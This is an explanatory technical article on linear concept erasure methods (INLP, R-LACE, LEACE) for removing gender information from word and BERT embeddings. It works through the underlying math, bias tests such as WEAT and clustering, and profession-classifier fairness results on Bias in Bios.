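# Removing gender bias by linear concept erasure: what INLP, R-LACE and LEACE achieve

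## How do INLP, R-LACE and LEACE remove gender from an embedding?

Linear concept erasure methods edit the vectors a language model uses so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. The concept can be a part of speech or the language of a text, but much of the early work concerned gender. Vectors learned from ordinary text link occupations to men or to women, and a search engine or hiring tool built on those vectors can reproduce those links. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that earlier "debiasing" of word vectors had hidden gender bias without removing it. The main methods developed since then are Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP, 2020), Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE, 2022) and Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE, 2023). Shauli Ravfogel, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, led the work on INLP and R-LACE and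 co-wrote the LEACE paper.

### Embeddings and the gender direction

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word or a text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly uses word2vec embeddings, which assign 300 numbers to each word based on the words that occur near it in Google News articles. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and differences between vectors represent relations. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", and also "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

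The gender direction is the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A word's score for how male- or female-leaning it is comes from multiplying its vector by the gender direction, number by number, and adding up the products. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The scores correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (rank correlation 0.51).

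A single pair of words is a noisy guide ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation), so Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, such as she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the difference within each. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, showed one direction $g$ that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Their debiasing then had two steps. "Neutralize" deletes the $g$ component from every word on a list of words that ought to be gender-neutral and rescales the result to unit length:

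$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

"Equalize" adjusts pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that they differ only along $g$ and a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender.

This method assumes that gender lies along $g$. Ten hand-picked pairs determine $g$, and no step checks whether a classifier could still find gender elsewhere in the embedding, which is the weakness Gonen and Goldberg criticized. Deleting principal components has also worked less well than LEACE in other uses. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compared the two for removing information such as source and language from document embeddings, and found that deleting principal components helped less consistently and strongly degraded the embeddings on a general benchmark.

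### Linear guardedness

All three methods treat gender as removed when a linear classifier cannot predict it from the embedding. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and decides by the resulting score. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of embeddings linearly guarded for gender if no linear classifier can predict gender more accurately than always guessing the more common one. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, replaces accuracy with loss, the penalty that training minimises. It says that embeddings $X$ linearly guard a label $Z$ if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor $b+WX$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The usual training losses, including logistic loss and squared error, are convex.

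With that definition the condition becomes very simple: guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. One half of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose every group has mean $\mu$. Jensen's inequality puts the average of a convex function at or above the function's value at the average, so within each group $z$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+WX,\,z)\mid Z=z\big]\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}\big(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z],\,z\big)=\mathcal{L}(b+W\mu,\,z).$$

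Averaged over the groups, the predictor's loss is at least that of the constant guess $b+W\mu$, so no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

The converse also holds. If no linear predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, then the group means are equal. At the best constant guess, where all weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the gap between a group's mean and the overall mean. If there is a gap, a small step down the slope gives a linear predictor with a lower loss than the constant.

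Defining erasure by loss instead of accuracy means that a linear classifier can still beat chance after erasure, because counting errors is not a convex loss. Suppose there are equal numbers of male- and female-leaning words along one axis. Two thirds of the male-leaning words sit at −1 and one third at +2, while two thirds of the female-leaning words sit at +1 and one third at −2. Both groups average zero, so gender is guarded, yet a cut at zero sorts two thirds of the words correctly. Logistic regression would not find that cut, since its best weight here is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rankings. When group means are equal, some linear scores can still help order people by a sensitive attribute, although a probe trained to the optimum on the same data outputs a constant.

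Equal means can also be put as zero covariance between each number in the embedding and the label, and this form says what an eraser has to do. The three methods all end in a projection, a linear map $P$ that gives the same result whether one applies it once or twice. The directions that it sends to zero make up its kernel, or null space, and their number is the rank of the erasure. Theorem 4.1 of *LEACE* states that an affine edit $r(x)=Px+b$ guards the label if and only if

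$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between embedding and label. For a binary label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ points along the difference between the two group means. An eraser must delete that direction, and it need not delete any other.

A two-dimensional example makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. Let $z$ be $+1$ for female-leaning and $-1$ for male-leaning words, with equal odds. Let the embeddings $x=(x_1,x_2)$ have mean zero and

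$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The group means are then $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so they differ only in $x_1$. The coordinate $x_2$ has no covariance with gender but correlates with $x_1$.

### INLP: train a classifier, delete its direction, repeat

INLP begins by training a linear classifier to predict gender. In the binary case the classifier has one weight vector $w$, and its score depends only on how far an embedding extends along $w$. INLP removes that component from every embedding,

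$$x \leftarrow x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w,$$

which is the orthogonal projection onto the null space of $w$. The classifier now gives every word the same score. A new classifier, trained on what remains, may still do better than chance, so INLP deletes its direction too, and continues until no classifier succeeds or a preset number of rounds is up.

In the word experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used the gender direction only to label words. From the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, another widely used set of word embeddings, they took the 7,500 that scored most male on the he–she difference, the 7,500 most female, and 7,500 near zero. They then ran 35 rounds of INLP with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate groups by the widest gap. INLP deletes whatever directions turn out to predict the labels, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted a direction chosen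 in advance.

Repeating the projection does limited damage to the geometry. Under mild conditions, each new weight vector is orthogonal to all earlier ones, so the whole sequence is equivalent to a single orthogonal projection onto the directions that none of the classifiers used. Each round shrinks the distance between two words by at most the difference between their components along the deleted direction, so two words with equal components stay exactly as far apart as before.

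Still, the number of rounds is large. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to erase gender from biographies embedded with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". The two-dimensional example suggests another explanation. With a least-squares classifier, the first weight vector is

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

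so INLP deletes the direction $(2,-1)$. The classifier gives $x_2$ a negative weight because subtracting some of $x_2$ cancels noise in $x_1$, even though $x_2$ by itself has no linear relation to gender. After the deletion all words lie on the line through $(1,2)$, and the group means sit at $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(-0.2,-0.4)$. They are closer than before but still apart, so a second classifier succeeds and INLP deletes the only direction left. Every word is now the zero vector. The means differed along one axis, and INLP needed two rounds and the whole space to make them equal.

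The best direction for predicting gender is generally the wrong one to delete. Ravfogel's own group proved this for least-squares regression in 2022. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain why the same holds for support vector machines. When the two groups are separable, the points on their outer edges alone can determine the weight vector. The bulk of each group then has no effect on it, and may stay well separated from the other group after the projection.

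Their alternative, Mean Projection, does not train a classifier. It removes each embedding's component along the difference between the two group means. This single projection makes the means equal, so by the theorem above it guards a binary concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group, in which case a linear classifier may still label many points correctly after the projection. The guarantee for convex losses still holds, but it does not extend to accuracy.

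### R-LACE: search for the projection that hurts the classifier most

INLP picks each direction because it helps a classifier and only afterwards finds out how much its removal hurts. R-LACE searches for the harmful projection directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fix a rank $k$ and set up a minimax game, an optimisation in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side maximises:

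$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\;\theta^{\top}Px_n\big).$$

Here $y_n$ is the gender label of embedding $x_n$, $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ dimensions. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss and the projection to raise it. The recommended $k$ is the smallest value at which the loss reaches its maximum.

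For squared error, the game has an exact solution. The best projection removes a single direction, given by the covariance between embeddings and labels, after which linear regression can't use the embeddings to predict the label. In the example this direction is the first axis, so R-LACE maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$ and keeps the second number, whereas INLP lost both. The mean squared edit, meaning the average squared distance between a vector before and after erasure, is 2, the variance of $x_1$. For INLP's two rounds together it is 4, the total variance.

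Classification with logistic loss has no such formula. The obstacle is the set $\mathcal{P}_k$, which is not convex: the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so gradient steps lead out of the set. R-LACE replaces $\mathcal{P}_k$ with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This hull is called the Fantope, and it consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total. For projections that delete $k$ of $D$ dimensions the total is $D-k$. (The definition printed in the paper has $k$, which fits the complementary matrix, the one that projects onto the deleted directions.) The algorithm then alternates:

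1. Hold $P$ fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take a gradient step on $P$ that raises it.
3. Move $P$ back to the nearest point of the Fantope, by adjusting its eigenvalues.

At the end, R-LACE rounds the matrix to an exact projection of rank $D-k$. The rounding seems to change little. In a run on GloVe with $k=6$, six eigenvalues were close to 1 and the rest close to 0 before rounding, nearly matching an exact projection onto six directions.

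These alternating steps are not guaranteed to reach the solution, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw the loss change unevenly. On GloVe they ran 50,000 iterations, trained a classifier to convergence against the current projection after every 1,000 batches, and kept the projection against which the classifier did worst. With enough iterations, they always found a projection that reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of guessing the majority class, and a rank of 1 was enough on both GloVe and BERT. This undercuts the earlier conclusion that there are dozens or hundreds of gender directions, at least for linear classifiers.

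### LEACE: delete the same direction with the smallest possible edit

LEACE replaces the search with a formula. Among all affine edits that leave zero covariance with the label, it picks the one with the smallest mean squared edit:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big),\qquad W=\big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}.$$

The superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and multiplies by $W$, which "whitens" the data so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions and their coordinates no longer correlate. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ then projects orthogonally onto the directions that covary with gender in the whitened space. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. For a binary concept, the subtracted part lies along at most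 one direction, as He and colleagues note. Fitting the map requires gender labels, but it can then be applied to embeddings without them.

With two groups the formula reduces to something easier to picture. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the group means and $\theta=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$ for the weights of the least-squares classifier. Then

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x)=x-\frac{\theta^{\top}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{\theta^{\top}\delta}\,\delta.$$

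LEACE scores each embedding with the same weights as the first least-squares classifier in INLP, but it subtracts along the difference between the means. In the example, $\theta$ points along $(2,-1)$ and $\delta$ along $(1,0)$, so LEACE subtracts $x_1-x_2/2$ from the first number and maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2/2,\,x_2)$. The mean squared edit is $2-1+0.5=1.5$, against 2 for R-LACE, although both leave a one-dimensional set of points. LEACE's edit is smaller because the two numbers are correlated. R-LACE sets $x_1$ to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from $x_2$, which has the same mean in both groups.

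LEACE's projection is generally oblique, meaning that it doesn't move points perpendicular to the subspace they land in. Earlier papers assumed that an orthogonal projection must be the least harmful because it moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. That holds once the subspace is fixed, but guardedness constrains only the kernel, which is what the projection deletes. LEACE can therefore choose the subspace that makes the edit smallest. Its solution is the smallest edit under every norm that comes from an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance.

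An oblique projection can, however, lengthen a vector, as when $(0,2)$ becomes $(1,2)$ in the example. When *LEACE* applied the method to successive layers of large language models, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation broke down. The paper stopped the growth by blending in enough of an orthogonal projection. The smallest edit is also not necessarily the most useful one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps the kernel of LEACE but chooses the subspace it projects onto to preserve the covariance between the embeddings and the intended task.

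LEACE's formula is exact, but users have to estimate the means and covariances in it from a sample. LEACE guarantees equal group means on that sample, but He and colleagues caution that they may differ on new data.

### The direction that every successful eraser deletes

For a binary concept, R-LACE and LEACE should remove the same direction, although R-LACE takes thousands of gradient steps and LEACE solves one equation. This is an inference from Theorem 4.1 of *LEACE*, which does not state it for R-LACE. A linear edit guards gender only if its kernel contains the difference between the group means. Rank-1 R-LACE uses an orthogonal projection with a one-dimensional kernel, so if it fully succeeds, the direction it deletes must be that difference. Since an orthogonal projection is determined by its kernel, the result is the same matrix that Mean Projection computes by subtracting one group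 mean from the other. LEACE deletes the same direction and differs only in where it puts the points afterwards.

R-LACE will reach full guardedness only approximately, because it finds its projection by gradient steps and judges it by whether a classifier falls to chance accuracy. The experiments still fit the inference. On BERT embeddings, *LEACE* found that the R-LACE solution was very close to its own but took about a hundred times as long to compute. The same theorem applies to INLP. If its rounds ever reach full guardedness, the directions they have deleted must include the difference between the means, along with everything else the classifiers found.

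## Do word embeddings pass the "Lipstick on a Pig" tests after linear erasure?

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE stop linear classifiers from predicting gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) set a stricter standard for debiased vectors, under which words that are not gendered by definition should no longer group by stereotype. Both also co-wrote the INLP paper, and Goldberg co-wrote the R-LACE paper. Those two papers used GloVe vectors to repeat most of the *Lipstick on a Pig* tests, and other researchers have since rerun some of them.

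### The critique and its tests

Gonen and Goldberg examined two sets of debiased vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues produced the first, Hard-Debiased, by removing the gender direction from word2vec vectors. Zhao and colleagues published the second, GN-GloVe, in 2018. They trained GloVe from scratch with a modified loss that concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Both teams define bias as a word's score along the gender direction, and their methods greatly reduce it by that definition.

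Gonen and Goldberg objected that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were before debiasing. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier that ignores explicit gender could still learn from words like these to favour men.

They used four tests:

- Clustering: they took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words by original score, and split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a set number of centres.
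- Bias by neighbours: for each word, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours that had been male- or female-leaning before debiasing. They then correlated that share with the word's own original score.
- Classification: they trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words. They tested it on the other 4,000.
- Word associations: they ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017.

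WEAT compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For example, it can measure whether career words such as "salary" lie closer to male names than family words such as "wedding" do. Let $s(t)$ be the average cosine similarity of word $t$ to the words in $A$ minus its average similarity to those in $B$. The effect size, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) sets it out, is

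$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{t\in X\cup Y}s(t)}.$$

WEAT's permutation test reshuffles the target words to estimate how often chance would produce an association as strong as the one observed. Gonen and Goldberg used three pairs of topics: career and family, maths and art, and science and art. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

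| Test | Hard-Debiased, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Words clustered with their own gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Accuracy of the RBF classifier | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors from the same corpus. All three WEAT associations also remained statistically significant in both sets, although the one for science and art was only just significant in Hard-Debiased (p = 0.047).

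A small example shows why deleting the gender direction is not enough. Suppose embeddings follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as in the earlier example, and a word counts as female-leaning when its first number is positive. The first axis then stands for the he–she direction. Because the two numbers are positively correlated, the group means differ along $(2,1)$. Deleting the first number leaves the means different in the second, so a linear classifier still works. Deleting the direction $(2,1)$ makes the means equal. With normally distributed vectors, though not with real word vectors, it also makes the labels independent of everything that remains, so no classifier of any kind could recover them.

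### INLP after 35 rounds

INLP prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender from word embeddings. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear support vector machine separated male-leaning from female-leaning GloVe words with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds, which is chance level. Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% after deleting ten hand-picked differences such as "woman" minus "man".

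For clustering, they used the 2,000 most biased words of each gender and measured how well the clusters matched gender with the V-measure, which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for none. The V-measure fell from 100% to 0.31% after erasure. If the two clusters are equally large, 0.31% means that about 53% of words are in the cluster that contains most words of their gender. For Hard-Debiased embeddings that share was 92.5%, which converts to a V-measure of about 62%.

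This is a big improvement, but it adds little to the linear result. With two clusters, k-means splits the space along a flat boundary, so it is a linear classifier and can't match gender once every linear classifier is at chance. The t-SNE result is more informative because t-SNE maps the space to two dimensions nonlinearly. When the embeddings were clustered after t-SNE, erasure reduced the overlap between clusters and gender from 83.88% to 0.44%.

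The WEAT associations also lost significance, with p-values of 0.855 for career and family, 0.302 for maths and art, and 0.761 for science and art.

After INLP, an RBF support vector machine, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, predicted gender no better than chance. But a neural network with one hidden layer, which is also nonlinear, still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. INLP therefore passes the original classification test but fails a close variant of it.

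Bias by neighbours changed least. Across a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original score and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734. This drop of 0.118 is slightly smaller than the 0.141 drop for Hard-Debiased in Gonen and Goldberg's test on professions. The comparison is rough because the embeddings differ, but it gives no sign that INLP did better than the method it was meant to improve on.

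It is less clear what a good result on this test would look like. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still count as male-leaning because it sits near other science professions that used to lean male. An eraser that preserves meaning should keep those words together because their subjects are related. So the correlation can't be used to separate leftover gender bias from similarity of topic. It is still a practical concern, because a classifier that learns to favour one science profession from biased hiring data will probably favour the neighbouring ones too, whatever the reason they are neighbours.

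### R-LACE: one deleted dimension

R-LACE gets the same linear result by deleting one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on the same GloVe data without the neutral words. In that comparison, INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after deleting 20 dimensions, and deleting up to ten of Bolukbasi and colleagues' principal components had no significant effect on accuracy.

The WEAT effect sizes roughly halved:

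| Association | Original $d$ | Principal components | INLP, one round | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Professions and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

INLP looks worse here than in its own paper because every method in this comparison deletes just one dimension, so INLP had one round instead of 35. The associations are still significant after that round (p between 0.007 and 0.022). R-LACE clearly achieves the most per deleted dimension, but the table does not show how it compares with the full version of INLP.

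After R-LACE, the p-values are between 0.062 and 0.073, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The associations may still be there, because the word sets are small, typically eight words each, so even a strong association can fail to reach significance. The effect sizes are around 0.8, and Caliskan and colleagues regard anything above 0.8 as high.

Nonlinear classifiers predicted gender more accurately after R-LACE than after INLP. Both an RBF support vector machine and a neural network with one hidden layer exceeded 90% accuracy, so R-LACE fails the critique's classification test. The paper does not report bias by neighbours on GloVe.

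Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, did run that test after R-LACE, but on word vectors from BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They compared a probe (a classifier trained to detect gender) with "indicator tasks", which measure the vectors directly and need no training. They left out explicitly gendered words and any sentence containing one. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but almost all the bias remained by two other measures. The WEAT effect size for career and family only fell from 1.17 to 1.13, and the neighbour correlation from 0.638 to 0.601.

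Levy and colleagues conclude that the indicators detect bias that need not be linear. This is plausible for neighbours but less so for WEAT. If all vectors have length one, the numerator of $d$ is

$$(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b),$$

where each bar marks the average of a word set. That is a linear measure. It becomes zero if the eraser deletes the whole difference between the average male name and the average female name. R-LACE equalises the averages of thousands of labelled words instead, and a handful of names may differ along another line. What is left in WEAT could therefore be linear gender information that the labels did not cover. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) fits this reading: it found that nonlinear erasure protected gender better against classifiers but did no better than linear erasure on WEAT.

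### Do more projections remove more bias?

INLP's 35 rounds left weaker WEAT associations than R-LACE's single projection, which might suggest that the extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by rerunning the INLP experiments alongside Mean Projection, which removes only the difference between the group means.

On most of the critique's tests, Mean Projection's single projection did as well as INLP's 35. It reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. A neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, against 85.0% after INLP, and the V-measure was 0.53%. Bias by neighbours was 74.5%, against 73.4% for INLP. The source prints these as percentages, but the INLP figures are the correlations from the original paper. Since Mean Projection and R-LACE should delete the same direction, 0.745 is also the best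 available guess for R-LACE on GloVe.

Mean Projection also disturbed the vectors less than INLP did. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words were compared before and after erasure, Mean Projection had changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP had changed 43. The difference was even clearer for first names. For example, the closest word to "robert" was "richard" both originally and after Mean Projection, but "pattinson" after INLP.

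INLP did better on two measures. One was SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the vectors. It rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after INLP but only to 0.385 after Mean Projection. R-LACE hardly changed it (from 0.399 to 0.392, with a different type of correlation). INLP's gain surprised Ravfogel and colleagues, since deleting dimensions loses information. They guessed that many vectors contain a gender component that is unrelated to how people judge similarity.

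The other measure was WEAT, where Haghighatkhah and colleagues report scores on a smaller scale than $d$:

| Association | Original | Mean Projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Maths and art | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Science and art | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

The negative score for science and art means that the association reversed direction and is about two thirds as strong as the original. The INLP paper's p-value of 0.761 does not show this reversal.

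To find out why INLP raised SimLex scores, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced most of its rounds with projections along random directions and repeated this 500 times. Mean Projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average score of 0.478, and eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486. INLP's own score of 0.489 is within the 95% range of both. Using 35 random projections and no gender removal still produced nearly two thirds of INLP's gain, with a score of 0.447. The improvement seems to come mainly from having fewer dimensions. The timing supports this, since most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when the linear classifier was already close to chance.

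Random projections also explained the WEAT results, but here only when applied after Mean Projection. They then brought the scores on average to INLP's level for career and family, slightly above it for maths and art, and close to zero for science and art. Without any gender removal first, they mostly made the associations slightly stronger. A targeted projection is therefore necessary, but there is no evidence that INLP's later rounds remove gender in particular. This also weakens the case that INLP's WEAT scores show an advantage over R-LACE.

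### LEACE on GloVe

*LEACE* tested gender removal on biographies embedded with BERT, not on static word vectors. Later papers on nonlinear erasure add little about GloVe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear methods such as LEACE. One version of its method therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, then a second projection aimed at nonlinear information. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) includes LEACE as a baseline on GloVe, but only in a plot of how well neural networks recover gender and how much of the original vector survives.

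Nobody appears to have run WEAT, the clustering test or bias by neighbours on GloVe vectors after LEACE. LEACE would almost certainly do well on the clustering test, because two-cluster k-means is a linear classifier. There is little reason to expect it to reduce bias by neighbours more than Mean Projection did. It deletes the same direction and makes a smaller average edit, so most words should keep their neighbours.

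### Labels that come from the gender direction

A weakness of all the GloVe experiments is that their gender labels come from the he–she direction, which "Lipstick on a Pig" had called inadequate. INLP, R-LACE and Mean Projection all learned from words with extreme he–she scores. Perfect accuracy before erasure is therefore guaranteed, because the he–she score is itself a linear classifier that separates these groups by definition. Bias by neighbours uses the same score to rate both each profession and the words around it.

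In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues reply that they use the direction only to get approximate labels and then measure bias in other ways. This defence is fair, and the results support part of it, because deleting directions learned from the labels works far better than deleting he–she or similar differences. But of the tests they ran, only WEAT uses word lists that do not depend on the he–she score, and R-LACE removed about half of the WEAT effect.

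The labels also cover only the extremes, 15,000 of the 150,000 words. He–she scores match people's ratings of stereotypes only moderately well, so a word can carry a strong stereotype and still score near zero. Such a word is not used to fit the eraser, except perhaps as a "neutral" example. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that all these projections depend on how representative the labelled words are, and that the experiments treat gender as binary and cover only English. In languages with grammatical gender, the same projection would probably delete a feature needed for correct grammar.

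## Does linear erasure make profession classifiers fairer, and what does it cost?

Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier could still favour men after debiasing. Tests on word lists can't show whether this happens, so the INLP, R-LACE and LEACE papers also trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies, and checked whether they identified men's and women's professions equally well.

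### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios* by searching sixteen web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for English lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent professions, which gave 397,340 biographies, typically about 70 words long. A classifier has to predict the profession from the text after the first sentence. For example, it should label a text about experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support and diabetes as "nurse".

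The gender labels are binary and come from the pronouns in each text. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels leave out people who are neither men nor women. They also can't be sure that people wrote their own biographies, so the label records only how the text refers to someone.

The dataset contains 118,400 professors, about 30% of the total, but only 1,406 rappers. Men make up 53.7% of the whole dataset, according to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which still uses it as a benchmark. But almost every profession skews toward one gender, and women are only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data.

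Classifiers trained on these texts use gender in their predictions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the pronouns, the predicted profession changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the type of classifier. Linear erasure needs to improve on a simpler method they also tried, "scrubbing", which deletes first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text. Scrubbing made the classifiers fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, but large differences remained in some professions.

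### The TPR gap

The true positive rate (TPR) for female surgeons is the share of them whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The TPR gap for a profession $y$ is the difference between the rates for women and men:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y=P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{woman},\,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=y\mid \text{man},\,Y=y),$$

where $Y$ is the true profession and $\hat Y$ the predicted one. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones, a gap of −0.165. Someone who used it to find surgeons would get a group that is 11.6% female, although women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the data. The pattern is general. Women do worse where they are the minority and better where they are the majority, and for this classifier the gap had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the profession.

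To get one number for all professions, Ravfogel and colleagues take the root mean square (RMS): square each gap, average the squares over the professions and take the square root. Suppose there were three professions with gaps of −0.165, +0.10 and +0.02. Their plain average is −0.015, which looks almost fair because the gaps cancel. The RMS is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13\left(0.165^2+0.10^2+0.02^2\right)}\approx 0.112.$$

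The RMS gap weights every profession equally, so rappers count as much as professors, while overall accuracy depends mostly on the large professions. Small professions also add noise, since the test data contain, for example, only about 350 rappers. If 50 of them were women and the classifier labelled 70% of those women correctly, chance alone would typically shift that rate by about six points. Even a perfectly fair classifier would therefore have an RMS gap above zero.

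### What the experiments found

In most of these experiments, BERT turns each biography into one vector, and a linear classifier, called the head, predicts the profession from it. Depending on the experiment, the researchers use either the pretrained BERT as released or a version they fine-tuned to predict professions. After erasure, they either freeze the head, keeping the weights it learned on the original vectors, or refit it by training it again on the erased ones.

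| Source | BERT | Method | Head | Accuracy, % | TPR gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 | pretrained | INLP, 300 rounds | refitted | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 | −48% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022 | pretrained | R-LACE, rank 1 | refitted | 79.14 → 78.86 | 0.145 → 0.109 | −25% |
| same | pretrained | R-LACE, rank 100 | refitted | 79.14 → 77.28 | 0.145 → 0.102 | −30% |
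| same | pretrained | INLP, rank 100 | refitted | 79.14 → 71.94 | 0.145 → 0.099 | −32% |
| same | fine-tuned | R-LACE, rank 1 | refitted | 85.12 → 85.09 | 0.123 → 0.117 | −5% |
| same | fine-tuned | INLP, rank 100 | refitted | 85.12 → 84.98 | 0.123 → 0.113 | −8% |
| same | fine-tuned | adversarial training, linear | trained with BERT | 85.12 → 84.92 | 0.123 → 0.124 | +1% |
| same | fine-tuned | adversarial training, neural | trained with BERT | 85.12 → 84.87 | 0.123 → 0.128 | +4% |
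| *LEACE* | pretrained | LEACE | frozen (probably) | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 | −58% |
| same | pretrained | LEACE | refitted | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 | −20% |
| *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* | fine-tuned | LEACE | frozen | 81.31 → 81.07 | 0.142 → 0.121 | −15% |
| same | fine-tuned | LEACE | refitted | 81.55 → 81.62 | 0.142 → 0.131 | −8% |

For adversarial training, "before" means the ordinary fine-tuned model.

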